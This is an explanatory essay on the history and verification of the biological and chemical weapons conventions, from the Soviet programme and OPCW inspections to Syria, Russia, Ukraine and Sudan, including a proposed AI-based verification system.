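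By then the Soviet Union had dissolved, and under American pressure the new Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in early 1992 that the programme had existed and had continued until that March. In May a newspaper quoted Yeltsin, who had been Communist Party chief of the Sverdlovsk region during the 1979 outbreak, as saying that the KGB had admitted the military was responsible for it. He promised to abolish the programme and dismiss the officers who ran it, but Leitenberg says Yeltsin did neither.

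### The Trilateral process

More defectors reported that the work was continuing, and in September 1992 the United States and Britain got Russia to sign a joint statement, usually called the Trilateral Agreement. Russia agreed to let the other two visit any non-military biological site at any time, and arrangements for military sites were to follow.

In the first exercise under the agreement, a Russian commission investigated Pasechnik's old institute with American and British observers present. According to Kelly, the observers asked the questions while the Russian commissioners looked on. The commissioners then concluded that nothing improper was happening.

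Proper visits to four Russian sites followed in October 1993 and January 1994. The visitors had to give only about 24 hours' notice, but they were limited to those four sites, and at three of them the parties argued over where the site ended. The Russians would open a neighbouring facility only if the visitors gave up another on their list. At three sites the visitors still found signs of work since 1975 that the stated purpose did not explain, such as large-scale production in buildings hardened against attack. Kelly says the visits bore out Pasechnik's account but produced no "smoking gun".

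Russia insisted on return visits, and the sites its inspectors chose included two owned by the drug company Pfizer. The company feared for its trade secrets and let them in only after Vice-President Al Gore intervened. Kelly regards agreeing to the return visits as a mistake, though one the two Western governments could hardly have avoided. It kept the process going, but it also diverted attention from Russia and allowed Moscow to make accusations of its own.

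At talks in London in April 1994, the Americans and the British gave a confidential account of their own past programmes, and the Russians offered nothing in return. A Russian presentation that October fell far short of what the others expected. Leitenberg blames Russian negotiators for the failure of the talks. Kelly adds that all three governments lacked the will to continue, because Western leaders had other business with Russia that was more likely to succeed. The last step in the process was a letter from the Russian foreign minister in April 1996, which the US secretary of state never answered.

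American and European aid to convert Biopreparat and agriculture ministry sites to civilian work did better than the inspections in one respect, because it gave Western officials access to the sites and, with it, some assurance that the work there was now legitimate. But no Western inspector has seen inside the Ministry of Defence's three main laboratories, at Sergiyev Posad, Kirov and Yekaterinburg (formerly Sverdlovsk).

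### Present accusations

The U.S. State Department (2025) judged in its April compliance report that Russia has an offensive biological weapons programme, in violation of the BWC, and that it absorbed the Soviet programme instead of dismantling it. The department cited renovation work at Sergiyev Posad and a law that makes it a crime to disclose information about the Soviet programme. BWC members have exchanged yearly declarations about their biological work since 1987, and Russia consistently reports "nothing new to declare" on defensive research. Russian officials have also denied, as Leitenberg and Zilinskas note, that the Soviet Union ever had an offensive programme, although Yeltsin had admitted it.

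The report reached the same conclusion about North Korea, which joined the convention in 1987. North Korea denies having biological weapons, and its only declaration, in 1990, stated that it had nothing relevant to report. The State Department was more cautious about China and Iran. It expressed concern about research in both countries that could have military uses, and said it could not tell whether China had eliminated an offensive programme that the department believed ran until at least the late 1980s.

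Moscow makes similar accusations against others. *US National Intelligence Documents Confirm Kyiv's Violation of the Biological Weapons Convention* (Feshchuk, 2026), a report for the Russian state outlet Vesti, quotes the head of Russia's chemical and biological defence troops as saying that newly released American documents prove a Ukrainian breach. Russia has a poor record of truthfulness on this subject. Leitenberg describes a Soviet campaign, begun in 1949, that accused the United States of using germ weapons, most famously in Korea, and concludes that all the accusations were fabricated.

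American accusations have a mixed record too. The 1984 accusation against the Soviet Union was right. In November 2001, as Jenni Rissanen recounts in the same yearbook as Kelly's chapter, the American delegate John Bolton accused Iraq and five other states of running secret germ-weapons programmes. American-led search teams found no active programme in Iraq after the 2003 invasion. Gaps in a country's declarations don't prove much either. In 2001 the *New York Times* revealed three secret American biodefence projects that the United States had reportedly left out of its declarations. The American government said the projects were defensive and lawful, and some experts disagreed.

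The published report on Russia contains mostly conclusions, and the underlying intelligence is classified. Its strongest public argument is that Russia could do a lot to clear itself by opening three laboratories but has refused for three decades. This refusal is grounds for serious suspicion but not proof, because a country might also refuse to open military laboratories that do secret defensive work.

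A recent death shows how little outsiders can still learn. In October 2026 Darya Shipilova, a 28-year-old researcher, died of an infection at a plague institute in the Siberian city of Irkutsk. Young (2026), in *Russia says lab worker didn't die of plague*, reports that Russia denied there had been a laboratory accident, while the World Health Organization asked for the cause of death. The Straits Times' *Inside the plague research labs at the heart of a Russian mystery* (2026) reports that foreign health officials were still waiting for an answer in mid-October. Anti-plague institutes had supported Soviet weapons work, according to Young, but nothing published connects the death with weapons. News of the death spread within days, whereas news of Sverdlovsk took most of a year.

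### Iraq and South Africa

The Soviet Union was not the only state to hide such a programme. South Africa became a party to the BWC in 1975, but its military began Project Coast in 1981. The project worked through front companies that posed as private laboratories, and its biological side aimed more at assassinating opponents of apartheid than at warfare. The public learned most of the details from hearings of the Truth and Reconciliation Commission in 1998. Iraq signed the convention in 1972 but did not ratify it until 1991, so it was not yet a full party during its programme of the 1980s. It filled bombs and missile warheads with germ agents before the 1991 Gulf War but did not use them. After its defeat, UN inspectors had far greater powers than any arms treaty provides, yet Iraq denied having had an offensive programme until July 1995. It admitted to the filled weapons only after Saddam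 Hussein's son-in-law, who had run its weapons industry, defected that August. No other programme matched the Soviet one in size, but civilian fronts and dependence on insiders for the truth also appear in much smaller programmes.

### Weapons developed but not used

The BWC did not stop the Soviet Union from developing germ weapons, but the Soviet Union did hold back from using them. There is no confirmed case of its using one after 1975, even in Afghanistan, where its army fought for most of the 1980s.

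The treaty deserves little credit for the Soviet Union's not using its germ weapons. The standby factories were for a major war with the United States, which never came. Fear of nuclear escalation may have done more to prevent the weapons' use than a convention whose other terms the Soviet government ignored. That fear is a less convincing explanation in Afghanistan, where the enemy had no comparable weapons. The army may have seen no advantage in using germs there, or may not have wanted to reveal that it had them.

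When the Soviet economy collapsed, tens of thousands of people from the programme with dangerous knowledge faced an uncertain future, yet Leitenberg finds that virtually no proliferation seems to have resulted. Western governments had by then begun funding civilian work for some of them.

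## Why chemical plants are inspected and germ laboratories are not

Verification shortens the time a state can cheat on an arms treaty undetected, and it lets a state that has complied prove it. The BWC has no inspectors, while the CWC's inspectors can enter even private factories. The technology does not obviously explain this difference, because a plant making nerve agent can look from outside like any other chemical plant, much as Biopreparat's weapons factories looked like vaccine factories.

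### What inspectors see besides the weapon

A state may refuse inspection even if it does not intend to cheat. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explain why in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020). An inspector who sees enough to rule out a violation usually also learns things a rival could use in an attack, such as where the country keeps its other weapons and how well it guards them. An honest state may therefore keep inspectors out, and its rival, unable to check, keeps its own weapons. The fear is reasonable, because in the 1990s American intelligence agencies went well beyond disarmament and used the UN inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services.

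The trade-off comes down to two quantities. Let *a* be the least access that would reveal a violation in time, and *b* the most access a state can grant without endangering itself. An agreement that both sides can trust is possible only if

$$a \le b$$

and nothing guarantees that it is. If satellites can see the weapon, *a* is close to zero and nobody needs to enter anything. If one factory makes both the banned weapon and the guidance systems for every permitted one, *a* may be a full tour of the building and *b* no more than the car park.

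### Distinguishability and integration

Both quantities depend on the technology, as Vaynman and Volpe argue in *Dual Use Deception* (2023). Their first variable, which determines how much monitoring a treaty needs (*a*), is distinguishability, or how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use. They judge it by the technology's physical appearance, how separately its military and civilian versions are developed, whether armed forces deploy it in a recognisable way, and how quickly someone could convert one version into the other. Between the world wars, a battleship under construction had heavy armour and mountings for big guns, so intelligence services could check compliance with the naval treaties from a distance. A fermenter full of bacteria has no comparable outward sign of military use.

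Their other variable, integration, is how widely the armed forces and the economy use a technology, and it determines how much an inspection would expose (*b*). An inspector looking for armed drones at a factory also learns about the parts they share with unarmed military drones and how many drones the country could build in a war. An inspector at a uranium enrichment plant learns a lot about enrichment but almost nothing about tanks. Vaynman and Volpe score military and civilian integration separately and assume that governments care most about military secrets, with commercial secrets a close second.

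The study is meant to cover every technology with which states have armed themselves in modern times, not just selected examples. It includes 24 technologies and 29 episodes, because a few technologies changed character over time.

| | Niche | Widely integrated |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Few obstacles to a treaty. Two episodes: long-range rockets since 1970, space technology before 1970 | Inspections expose too much, but states can often do without them. Sixteen episodes, including warships, aircraft and artillery |
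| **Hard to distinguish** | Intrusive inspection needed but bearable. Six episodes, including nuclear technology, chemical technology and biotechnology before 1953 | The "dead zone": inspection both necessary and intolerable. Five episodes: biotechnology since 1953, cyber weapons, recent drones, motor vehicles, space technology since 1970 |

Nuclear technology shows why the two variables have to be considered separately. A plant that makes fuel for power stations can also make the explosive material for a bomb, so hardly anyone would have trusted the Non-Proliferation Treaty without inspections of those plants. States could accept these inspections because nuclear work is separate from the rest of the economy and the armed forces. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use the IAEA as cover for industrial spies, but the secrets they feared losing were nuclear. They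 also saw an advantage in being inspected, because the Soviet Union would have less reason to attack West Germany if it could confirm that the country had no bomb programme.

### Politics as the rival explanation

Vaynman and Volpe accept that politics affects arms treaties and claim only that technology has an effect of its own. A critic could object that technology is a detail, because governments sign when relations are good or when a superpower pressures them. The usual account of the Non-Proliferation Treaty fits this objection, since it holds that the superpowers wanted to stop the bomb spreading and pressed everybody else to join. That pressure explains why there was a treaty, but not why so many states found its inspections tolerable.

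Their best evidence comes from cases where the same two governments negotiated over different technologies at the same time. In June 1979 the United States and the Soviet Union signed SALT II, which limited long-range missiles. Their parallel talks on anti-satellite weapons had stalled by then, well before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan soured relations that December. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it, and the two sides could not agree whether the American space shuttle, which had not yet flown, counted as a weapon. They tried again in the late 1980s and failed, while they worked out detailed inspections for missiles. A 1984 American report gave both halves of the trade-off as reasons, saying that nobody could verify a full ban, because systems built for other missions could attack satellites, and that inspections would disclose too much.

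Missiles once presented the same difficulty. When the superpowers discussed a freeze in 1964, the Americans wanted to inspect space-launch centres as well as missile bases, because the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and space launches. The Soviet side refused. By the early 1970s the military missiles stood in hardened silos, while space rockets still flew from open pads at well-known sites. American negotiators stopped asking for inspections, and the first limits followed. Better reconnaissance satellites and more equal arsenals also helped.

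These comparisons hold the governments constant but don't control for how much each side wanted the weapon. Perhaps both superpowers valued the option of attacking satellites more than another thousand missiles. Vaynman and Volpe also did the scoring themselves, and "integration" leaves a lot of room for judgement.

Vaynman and Volpe give chemical technology and biotechnology since 1953 the same scores: hard to distinguish, little integrated into the armed forces, and highly integrated into the civilian economy. The scores alone cannot explain why the chemical weapons convention has inspectors and the biological one does not. Vaynman and Volpe attribute the difference to industry. By the 1990s chemical manufacturing was mature, used to government inspectors, and had few processes left that a competitor would pay to see, whereas biotechnology firms depended on unpublished research and fought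 to protect it. This is plausible, but it looks like an explanation fitted to a known outcome.

The trade-secrets explanation also fits badly with the dates. States signed the BWC in 1972. The technique that launched genetic engineering came in 1973, and American regulators approved the first genetically engineered drug in 1982, so the industry whose secrets supposedly ruled out inspection barely existed when negotiators left inspection out of the treaty. A simpler explanation is that the Soviet Union would not allow inspectors on its territory. American officials did not press the point. They had found little military use for germ weapons and assumed that the Soviets had little reason to cheat. The Soviet Union also refused mandatory inspection of chemical weapons until 1987. After it gave way, negotiators had a convention ready for signature within six years.

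Soviet politics better explains why the 1972 treaty left out inspections, while the technological theory better explains why nobody has managed to add them since. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that no treaty might have been better than one with the BWC's compliance problems. That seems doubtful, at least for the United States, because it had decided to give up its germ weapons before the treaty existed, and the treaty later gave it legal grounds for demanding that the Soviet Union do the same.

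### How the OPCW checks

Verification under the CWC starts with declarations. Within 30 days of joining, a state must declare any chemical weapons it has, where it keeps them, and any plant that has produced them since 1946. After that it reports every year on the civilian plants that make or use chemicals of concern. Eight states declared stockpiles, and Russia and the United States together held more than nine-tenths of the total. OPCW inspectors watched the destruction plants while they were running. Destruction of the declared stockpiles, 72,304 tonnes of chemical agent in all, was originally due by 2007 and finished in July 2023, when the United States destroyed its last declared munition.

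The convention sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules, which determine what a state must report and how closely the OPCW inspects civilian plants. Schedule 1 holds warfare agents such as sarin, which have almost no peaceful use. A state may keep at most one tonne of them in total, for research, medicine and protection. Schedule 2 chemicals have legitimate uses, but seldom in very large quantities. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry uses in bulk, such as phosgene, which was among the deadliest gases of the First World War and is now used to make plastics. The schedules do not define what a chemical weapon is. An army that uses chlorine to poison people breaks the convention, even though chlorine is not on any schedule.

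Routine inspections are also stricter for chemicals of greater concern. A plant that handles significant amounts of a Schedule 2 chemical gets at least 48 hours' notice of a visit, which can last four days. Schedule 3 plants, and factories making other organic chemicals that somebody could adapt to weapons work, get five days' notice of a one-day visit. Inspectors compare the site and its records with the declaration and look for any sign of Schedule 1 chemicals. In the years before the Covid pandemic, the OPCW carried out 241 industry inspections a year. Several thousand plants were open to inspection, so a typical plant could go many years without a visit.

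These visits are good at establishing that a declaration is correct but much worse at establishing that it is complete, because inspectors visit only the sites it lists. For undeclared sites, the convention allows challenge inspections, in which any member can have inspectors sent to any place in another member's territory and the accused state has no right to refuse. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote within 12 hours that the request is frivolous or abusive. The inspected state may learn of the visit only 12 hours before the team lands, but it then has up to 108 hours before it must let the team inside the perimeter. Inspectors can watch the exits for part of that time.

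No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has ever requested a challenge inspection, though the United States and others have accused several states of violations. An accuser would have to reveal some of what it knows, and perhaps how it found out. The four or five days before inspectors get in may also be enough to clean a building, and a guilty state that passed could then cite the result as evidence of its innocence. The threat of inspection may still deter some cheats. But since no member has used this right in nearly thirty years, it provides only weak evidence that inspection can find a hidden programme.

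The chemical industry helped make all this acceptable. Chemical companies already lived with domestic safety and environmental inspectors, and they worked with the negotiators on procedures that would protect their trade secrets. Governments tried the procedures out in real factories before the text was final. Even in a challenge inspection, the host can "manage" access by covering equipment with a cloth or locking papers in a safe, provided it makes a reasonable effort to satisfy the inspectors in some other way. A cheating state can also use managed access to hide evidence. Inspectors who analyse a sample on site can run the instrument in a mode that reports only chemicals relevant to the convention and hides everything else in the sample. In terms of the inequality, these measures provide more verification for each unit of exposure.

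Companies also had a commercial motive. The convention restricts trade in scheduled chemicals with states that have not joined it, and American manufacturers lobbied the Senate to ratify it in 1997 partly to avoid losing exports.

### The protocol that failed in 2001

The BWC's members began working on verification as soon as the Cold War ended. In 1992 and 1993 a group of government experts examined 21 possible verification measures and concluded that none would be enough alone but that some would be useful in combination. From 1995 negotiators under the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth worked on a binding protocol, and by the spring of 2001 Tóth had a compromise text of about 200 pages. It would have required members to declare their biodefence programmes, their highest-security laboratories and certain production plants. A new organisation would have made short visits to randomly chosen declared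 sites and could have investigated a suspected violation at a member's request.

That July the American delegation announced that it could not support the text and that no redrafting would change its position. Its main argument was that the protocol would not catch cheats. A weapons programme can fit into an ordinary laboratory, which a cheat would leave undeclared, so the random visits would mostly burden honest states. The visits would also risk exposing the secrets of American biodefence work and of the world's largest drug industry, whose companies remembered the Russian inspections of Pfizer's sites a few years earlier. Washington also feared that the protocol would weaken the Australia Group, an informal group of states that coordinate export controls on materials for chemical and biological weapons.

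The European Union and many other governments thought an imperfect protocol much better than none. They thought cheating would be harder and riskier for a state that had to declare its main facilities, keep its story consistent and face a possible investigation, though they never expected the protocol to expose every hidden laboratory. Some governments besides the United States also remained unconvinced. Iran, China and several developing countries wanted the protocol to curb the export controls that the Americans wanted to protect, and Russia wanted agreed definitions and threshold quantities, which other delegations saw as loopholes. Because the United States refused the protocol, none of these governments had to say whether they would have accepted the final text.

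American negotiators weakened the visits to protect secrets, and the weakened visits were then not worth even a small risk to those secrets, as one would expect when *a* is larger than *b*. Critics complained that the negotiators had spent years watering down the visits and then rejected them as too weak, but this reasoning makes the two decisions less contradictory than they look. About six weeks after the rejection, the *New York Times* reported on undeclared American biodefence projects, which showed that the government did have sensitive work that visitors might have asked about.

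Politics mattered as well as technology. The new Bush administration disliked multilateral treaties in general, and in December 2001 it proposed ending the negotiators' mandate altogether. The proposal disrupted that year's review conference so badly that the members suspended it for twelve months. But the same administration stayed in the CWC and continued to admit its inspectors.

### The working group and the AI proposal

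Members took 21 years to put verification back on the agenda. In 2022 they gave the working group a mandate to develop measures to strengthen the convention, "including possible legally binding measures" (quoted in Littlewood and Lentzos, 2024). Progress since then has been slow. A session in December 2025 ended without a final report, and the members' annual meeting a few days later opened and closed on the same day. CBW Events' *A brief Meeting of States Parties and a chance for more consultations* (2025) attributes this to procedural objections from Russia, which had made the same objections in the two previous years and had no open support from other delegations.

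The draft text came closer to agreement in 2026. According to Richard Guthrie's CBW Events report *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026), the convention's small support unit had marked 93.5 per cent of it green, for agreed wording, or yellow by late August. Almost all the points on what future verification talks should cover were green. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who had presided over the 2022 conference, was optimistic but warned that the process might collapse if the group failed to agree. A few individual delegates had begun to wonder whether another forum might work better, and Guthrie thought the Geneva Protocol was an obvious choice.

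The tenth and last session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026, before delegates had agreed on the report. UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked them that day to reach consensus by the end of the week, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat*.

Even if the BWC Working Group reached agreement in Geneva, inspections would still be a long way off. Under its mandate, reproduced in the *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), the group sends conclusions and recommendations to the next review conference, where the convention's members decide on any further action. On verification, the December 2025 drafts recommended setting up another working group.

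In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his government would lead an effort to enforce the BWC by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The United States published few details, though it sent an under-secretary of state to a meeting on the idea in Geneva that December. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* suggests that such a system could read members' yearly declarations in many languages, compare them with scientific papers, patents, budgets and purchasing notices, and alert a human analyst to oddities, such as a laboratory that suddenly stops publishing.

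Software that works on public information is attractive because it needs no access to anybody's laboratory, but a cheat has a good deal of control over what becomes public. In the year that the Georgetown article cites, 113 of the 190 members submitted declarations, and 74 of those kept them restricted, so outsiders can read only 39. The system would have the most information about the states that are already the most open and would probably flag them most often. It would also face the old problem of distinguishability, because an unusual purchase of laboratory equipment looks the same whatever the buyer intends. Smith, Brockmann and Bromley (2026), in *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation*, describe ideas for detecting weapons programmes with AI as largely untested and in some cases politically contentious. They see more immediate promise in simpler uses, such as checking a government's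 own reports for inconsistencies before it submits them.

### Syria's false declaration

Syria is the best test so far of whether inspectors like the OPCW's would catch a determined liar if the BWC had them. Syria joined the CWC in 2013, when the United States threatened air strikes after a sarin attack on Ghouta, outside Damascus. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. The last of these left the country in June 2014, in the middle of a civil war, and ships and plants abroad had destroyed nearly all of them by the end of the year. Without the convention and its inspectors, it is hard to see how anyone could have removed so much so quickly.

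The inspectors had better access than usual because the Executive Council had given them the right to visit any site that a member state linked to the Syrian programme, without a formal challenge inspection. Even so, the OPCW told its members year after year that it could not consider Syria's declaration accurate and complete. A special OPCW team began checking the declaration in 2014 and soon found gaps. Samples contained traces of warfare agents that did not match what Syria had declared, and the government kept amending its declaration as the team asked questions. It also obstructed the work, and from 2021 it refused a visa to one of the team's leading experts. By the time President Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024, the team had raised 26 issues and resolved seven.

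Syria's new government arranged 32 visits to suspected sites for the inspectors and handed over more than 60,000 pages of documents, according to the United Nations' *‘Momentous Discovery’ Marks ‘Major Leap Forward’ in Accountability for Syria’s Chemical Weapons*. In May 2026 an OPCW team found a "significant amount" of undeclared weapons and related material, including rockets of the type that had carried the sarin in 2013. Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026) reports that by September the Syrian authorities had destroyed at least 42 aerial bombs, the first such work since 2014. Russia, Assad's old ally, told the Security Council that the OPCW had compromised itself long ago and that its latest findings needed careful checking. But the evidence against the former government no longer comes only from the OPCW, since Syria's own representative has told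 the Council that the weapons belonged to Assad's arsenal.

More than twelve years passed between Syria's false declaration and the find, almost as long as the fifteen or so years for which Biopreparat stayed largely secret. But other governments knew more in the Syrian case. Western governments argued through most of the 1980s about whether the Soviet Union had a programme at all, whereas inspectors in Syria identified specific gaps in its declaration within a couple of years. Any government that read their reports knew that Assad might still have chemical weapons. A clean report in 2014 would have been worse than no report. The inspectors had good reason for doubt, but they could not find the weapons while the government that had hidden them still controlled the sites.

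Even a cooperative government may be unable to account for all its chemical weapons. Israeli aircraft bombed chemical weapons sites in Syria after Assad's fall, which kept weapons out of other hands but complicated the search, and the OPCW had to evacuate its team in March 2026 because of the war with Iran. *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) quotes an interview in which Mohamad Katoub, Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, said he did not believe a completely accurate declaration would ever be possible.

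## Who has used chemical weapons since 1925, and against whom

In the First World War, gas killed roughly 90,000 soldiers, or about 1 per cent of the war's military dead, and injured more than a million. The death toll is uncertain because more than half of it is an estimate for Russia, whose records were poor. Germany made the first large attack at Ypres in Belgium on 22 April 1915, when its troops released chlorine upwind of French lines. Britain used chlorine in return that September. By 1918 the armies had released about 124,000 tonnes of poison, including chlorine and phosgene, which damage the lungs, and mustard agent, which blisters the skin and eyes.

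No later war has come near that scale. The states that have used chemical weapons since the Geneva Protocol of 1925 have mostly used them on people who had none. That pattern suggests that the ability to retaliate with the same type of weapon protects a country, and that the law has done little.

### From Morocco to Halabja

Spain was already using mustard agent against rebels in the Rif mountains of Morocco when diplomats signed the Protocol, and the Rif War went on until 1927. *Chemical Weapons and the Hierarchy of Victims* (Horschig and Tezcür, 2021) points out that the other European powers knew about the chemical attacks and stayed silent.

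Italy and Ethiopia had both joined the Protocol by the time Italy invaded in October 1935. From that December, Italian aircraft bombed and sprayed Ethiopian soldiers and villagers with mustard agent. Italy cited Ethiopian atrocities as justification. Casualty estimates range from thousands to tens of thousands, and none is reliable. The evidence for the attacks is very strong, because foreign Red Cross doctors treated the burns, Italian military archives contain records of the bombs, and Italy's defence ministry admitted the use of gas in 1996.

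Japan used gas in China from 1937, mostly irritants that drove soldiers out of their positions, but also the blister agents mustard and lewisite. It had signed the Protocol but did not ratify it until 1970. Chinese historians count about 2,000 uses and tens of thousands of casualties. Those totals are hard to check, but Japanese military documents confirm that its army used gas, and Japan is still digging up and destroying the shells the army left behind.

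Egypt intervened in North Yemen's civil war in the 1960s and dropped phosgene and mustard bombs on villages that supported the royalists. The attacks probably killed more than a thousand people. The evidence is strongest for 1967, when Red Cross doctors examined victims and concluded that poison gas had killed them, and weaker for the earlier attacks, which began in 1963. Egypt, a party to the Protocol since 1928, denied using chemical weapons.

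Iraq's use of chemical weapons against Iran in their 1980–1988 war was the heaviest since 1918. Iraq began with mustard agent in 1983 and then became the first country to use nerve agents in battle. These chemicals, such as tabun and sarin, disrupt signals between nerves and muscles, so victims stop breathing. Iraq later told UN inspectors that it had used about 2,500 tonnes of agent in all, around 2 per cent of the First World War total. Estimates of Iranian casualties range from about 50,000 to more than 100,000. UN specialists confirmed the attacks during the war, in 1984 and again in later years.

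On 16 March 1988 Iraqi aircraft gassed Halabja, a Kurdish town inside Iraq that Iranian and Kurdish forces had just captured, killing between 3,200 and 5,000 people, nearly all civilians. American officials suggested at first that Iran shared the blame, but survivors' testimony and captured Iraqi documents leave no serious doubt that Iraq carried out the attack. Horschig and Tezcür find no conclusive evidence that Iran used chemical weapons systematically at any point in the Iran-Iraq War.

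### Counting attacks in Syria

The deadliest chemical attack of the Syrian civil war hit Ghouta on 21 August 2013. UN inspectors who were already in Damascus confirmed within weeks that rockets had delivered sarin. Estimates of the death toll range from several hundred to more than 1,400.

Most attacks were far smaller, and no official body investigated them all. *Nowhere to Hide* (Schneider and Lütkefend, 2019), from the Global Public Policy Institute (GPPi) in Berlin, gives the fullest count. It confirmed at least 336 chemical attacks and attributed about 98 per cent of them to the government of Bashar al-Assad and the rest to the Islamic State group. About 90 per cent of the attacks came after Ghouta and the American threat of air strikes that led Syria to join the CWC. GPPi's updated count reached 349 by May 2020.

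The researchers had collected 519 reports of attacks by 2020 and graded the evidence for each. They counted an attack only if they judged it "credibly substantiated", "established" or "comprehensively confirmed", which excluded about a third of the reports. According to WHYY's *More than 300 chemical attacks launched during Syrian Civil War, study says*, they drew on aid groups, monitoring networks, local authorities, international bodies, private firms and online material, and suspected that the true number was higher. UN and OPCW investigators, who need much stronger proof before they name a culprit, have formally blamed the Syrian government for only a small fraction of these attacks. The GPPi figure is therefore good evidence of a sustained campaign, but any single entry in the lowest grade could be wrong.

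Gizmodo's *More Than 300 Chemical Weapons Attacks in Syria* reports that improvised chlorine bombs accounted for 89 per cent of the attacks. Chlorine is much less deadly than sarin, but water works and factories need it, so a government can buy it openly. The attacks therefore continued after Syria gave up its declared stock of nerve agents. Schneider and Lütkefend see the chlorine attacks as part of a strategy to punish civilians in rebel areas, closely tied to the conventional bombing.

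### Poisonings attributed to Russia

In March 2018 Sergei Skripal, a former Russian military officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter collapsed from poisoning in Salisbury, England. Both survived, but a local woman who later came into contact with the poison died. Laboratories working for the OPCW confirmed Britain's finding that the poison was a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents developed by Soviet chemists. The OPCW did not say who had used it, but British police traced the attack to Russian military intelligence officers.

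The Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny fell ill on a flight over Siberia in August 2020, and German and OPCW laboratories found a nerve agent of the Novichok family in his samples. He recovered, returned to Russia and died in an Arctic prison in February 2024. Two years later Britain, France, Germany, Sweden and the Netherlands announced that samples from his body contained epibatidine, a toxin found in South American dart frogs, and held Russia responsible. Using a toxin to kill breaches both the BWC and the CWC. Russia denies any part in these poisonings.

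The laboratory evidence is strong in all three cases, but attribution rests on police work, intelligence and the argument that few others had both the poison and the opportunity. Fear of retaliation in kind is hardly relevant to these cases, because a government that poisons one person in secret does not expect a gas attack in return.

### Gas at the front in Ukraine

The claims about Russia's war in Ukraine rest on three kinds of evidence: laboratory findings from the OPCW, intelligence assessments, and Ukraine's own count.

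The OPCW has confirmed the presence of CS, the tear gas that many police forces use. The CWC lets police use it domestically but prohibits riot control agents as a method of warfare (OPCW, 2025). That rule settled an old argument over whether tear gas could be used in war. The United States used thousands of tonnes of CS in Vietnam, partly to drive soldiers out of tunnels and bunkers, and maintained that the Geneva Protocol did not cover it.

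OPCW teams have reported three times on samples from the front line in the Dnipropetrovsk region. In November 2024 two laboratories, working separately for the OPCW (2024), found CS in a grenade from a Ukrainian trench and in the soil beside it. The February 2025 report covered three incidents from the previous October, and all the grenades contained CS or traces of it. OPCW's *Report of the Technical Assistance Visit* (2025), published that June, describes a small drone that came down near Mariivka on 28 February carrying two gas grenades. A Ukrainian guard had intercepted the drone's video feed and watched it approach his dugout, and another guard shot at it from about 30 metres. Ukrainian investigators collected the samples, but the OPCW team interviewed witnesses, checked the time stamps on photographs and messages, and confirmed that the chain of custody was unbroken.

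None of these reports identifies who used the grenades. *OPCW Finds More Chemical Weapons Use in Ukraine* (Rozei, 2025) explains that their mandate was only to establish whether the grenades came from the front line. According to Meduza's *Ukrainian investigation finds Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops, AP reports* (2026), a Ukrainian investigation published in November 2026 is the first to link the CS to the Russian military, partly through a video on a pro-Russian channel that shows a grenade falling on Ukrainian troops in September 2024. The OPCW confirmed that Ukraine's methods met its technical standards, which is not an endorsement of the conclusion.

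In July 2025 the Dutch and German intelligence services reported that Russian forces were also using a more dangerous chemical, chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War that can kill in high doses. Novaya Gazeta Europe quotes their finding that Russia now used such chemicals as "standard practice" to force soldiers into the open, where conventional weapons could kill them. The Dutch defence minister linked at least three Ukrainian deaths directly to chemical weapons and said that over 2,500 of the injured had reported symptoms. The three deaths understate the effect of the gas because a soldier who flees a dugout and dies from shellfire does not count as a chemical casualty. The agencies have not published their evidence on chloropicrin, and the OPCW's three reports do not confirm the finding.

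Ukraine's count is much larger than anything outsiders have checked. *Over 13,300 cases of russia's use of chemical agents on the battlefield*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, describes occasional incidents in 2023, a sharp rise from 2024 and constant use along the whole front in the first half of 2026. The count was about 6,900 in March 2025, over 12,500 a year later, over 13,300 by May 2026 and about 14,000 by November, and soldiers needed medical care in some 3,000 of those cases. It grew by roughly 470 a month in the year to March 2026 and by fewer than 200 a month afterwards. Either Russia is using gas less, which is not how the ministry describes it, or the way of recording incidents has changed.

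Russia rejects all of this. *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that Russia's envoy to the OPCW said the Ukrainian investigation relied on a fabricated post from a defunct Telegram channel. Russia had also objected to the OPCW's second report, alleging discrepancies and doubtful custody of the samples. In July 2026, according to the state outlet Vesti, Russia accused Ukrainian forces of using chloropicrin munitions on 6 January and 17 April. In October its envoy again accused them of using toxic chemicals and riot control agents. Ukraine calls such charges disinformation. In May 2024 the OPCW considered both countries' accusations insufficiently substantiated, and it has since confirmed CS in samples from Ukrainian positions. The Russian denials are also hard to reconcile with a May 2023 Meduza story, in which a Kremlin-backed news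 channel reported that Russian troops had used tear-gas grenades.

### The allegations against Sudan

Sudan's army has been fighting the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces (RSF) since April 2023. The best-documented allegation is that aircraft dropped barrels of chlorine near the al-Jaili oil refinery, north of Khartoum, in September 2024, when the RSF held the area. Former OPCW officials interviewed eight Sudanese witnesses in Nairobi. Two of them, interviewed separately, described an aircraft, barrel-like objects and a strange smell, and said that about 20 workers then had trouble breathing. According to allAfrica's *Diplomatic Setback At the Hague Fuels Pressure On Sudan* (2026), the interviewers found the testimony credible and consistent but could not identify the substance or conclude that it was a weapon.

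In September 2026 the *Washington Post* described documents from Middle Eastern security officials pointing to a stock of 290 chemical munitions and to the diversion of chlorine meant for civilian use. Experts the newspaper consulted found the documents credible but said that proof would require access to the sites. Sudan's authorities deny using chemical weapons. The government said in July that it was ready to work with the OPCW, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Sudan Opens Door to Int'l Probe into Chemical Weapons Allegations* (2026). It told the CWC's members in November that a national committee was looking into the claims.

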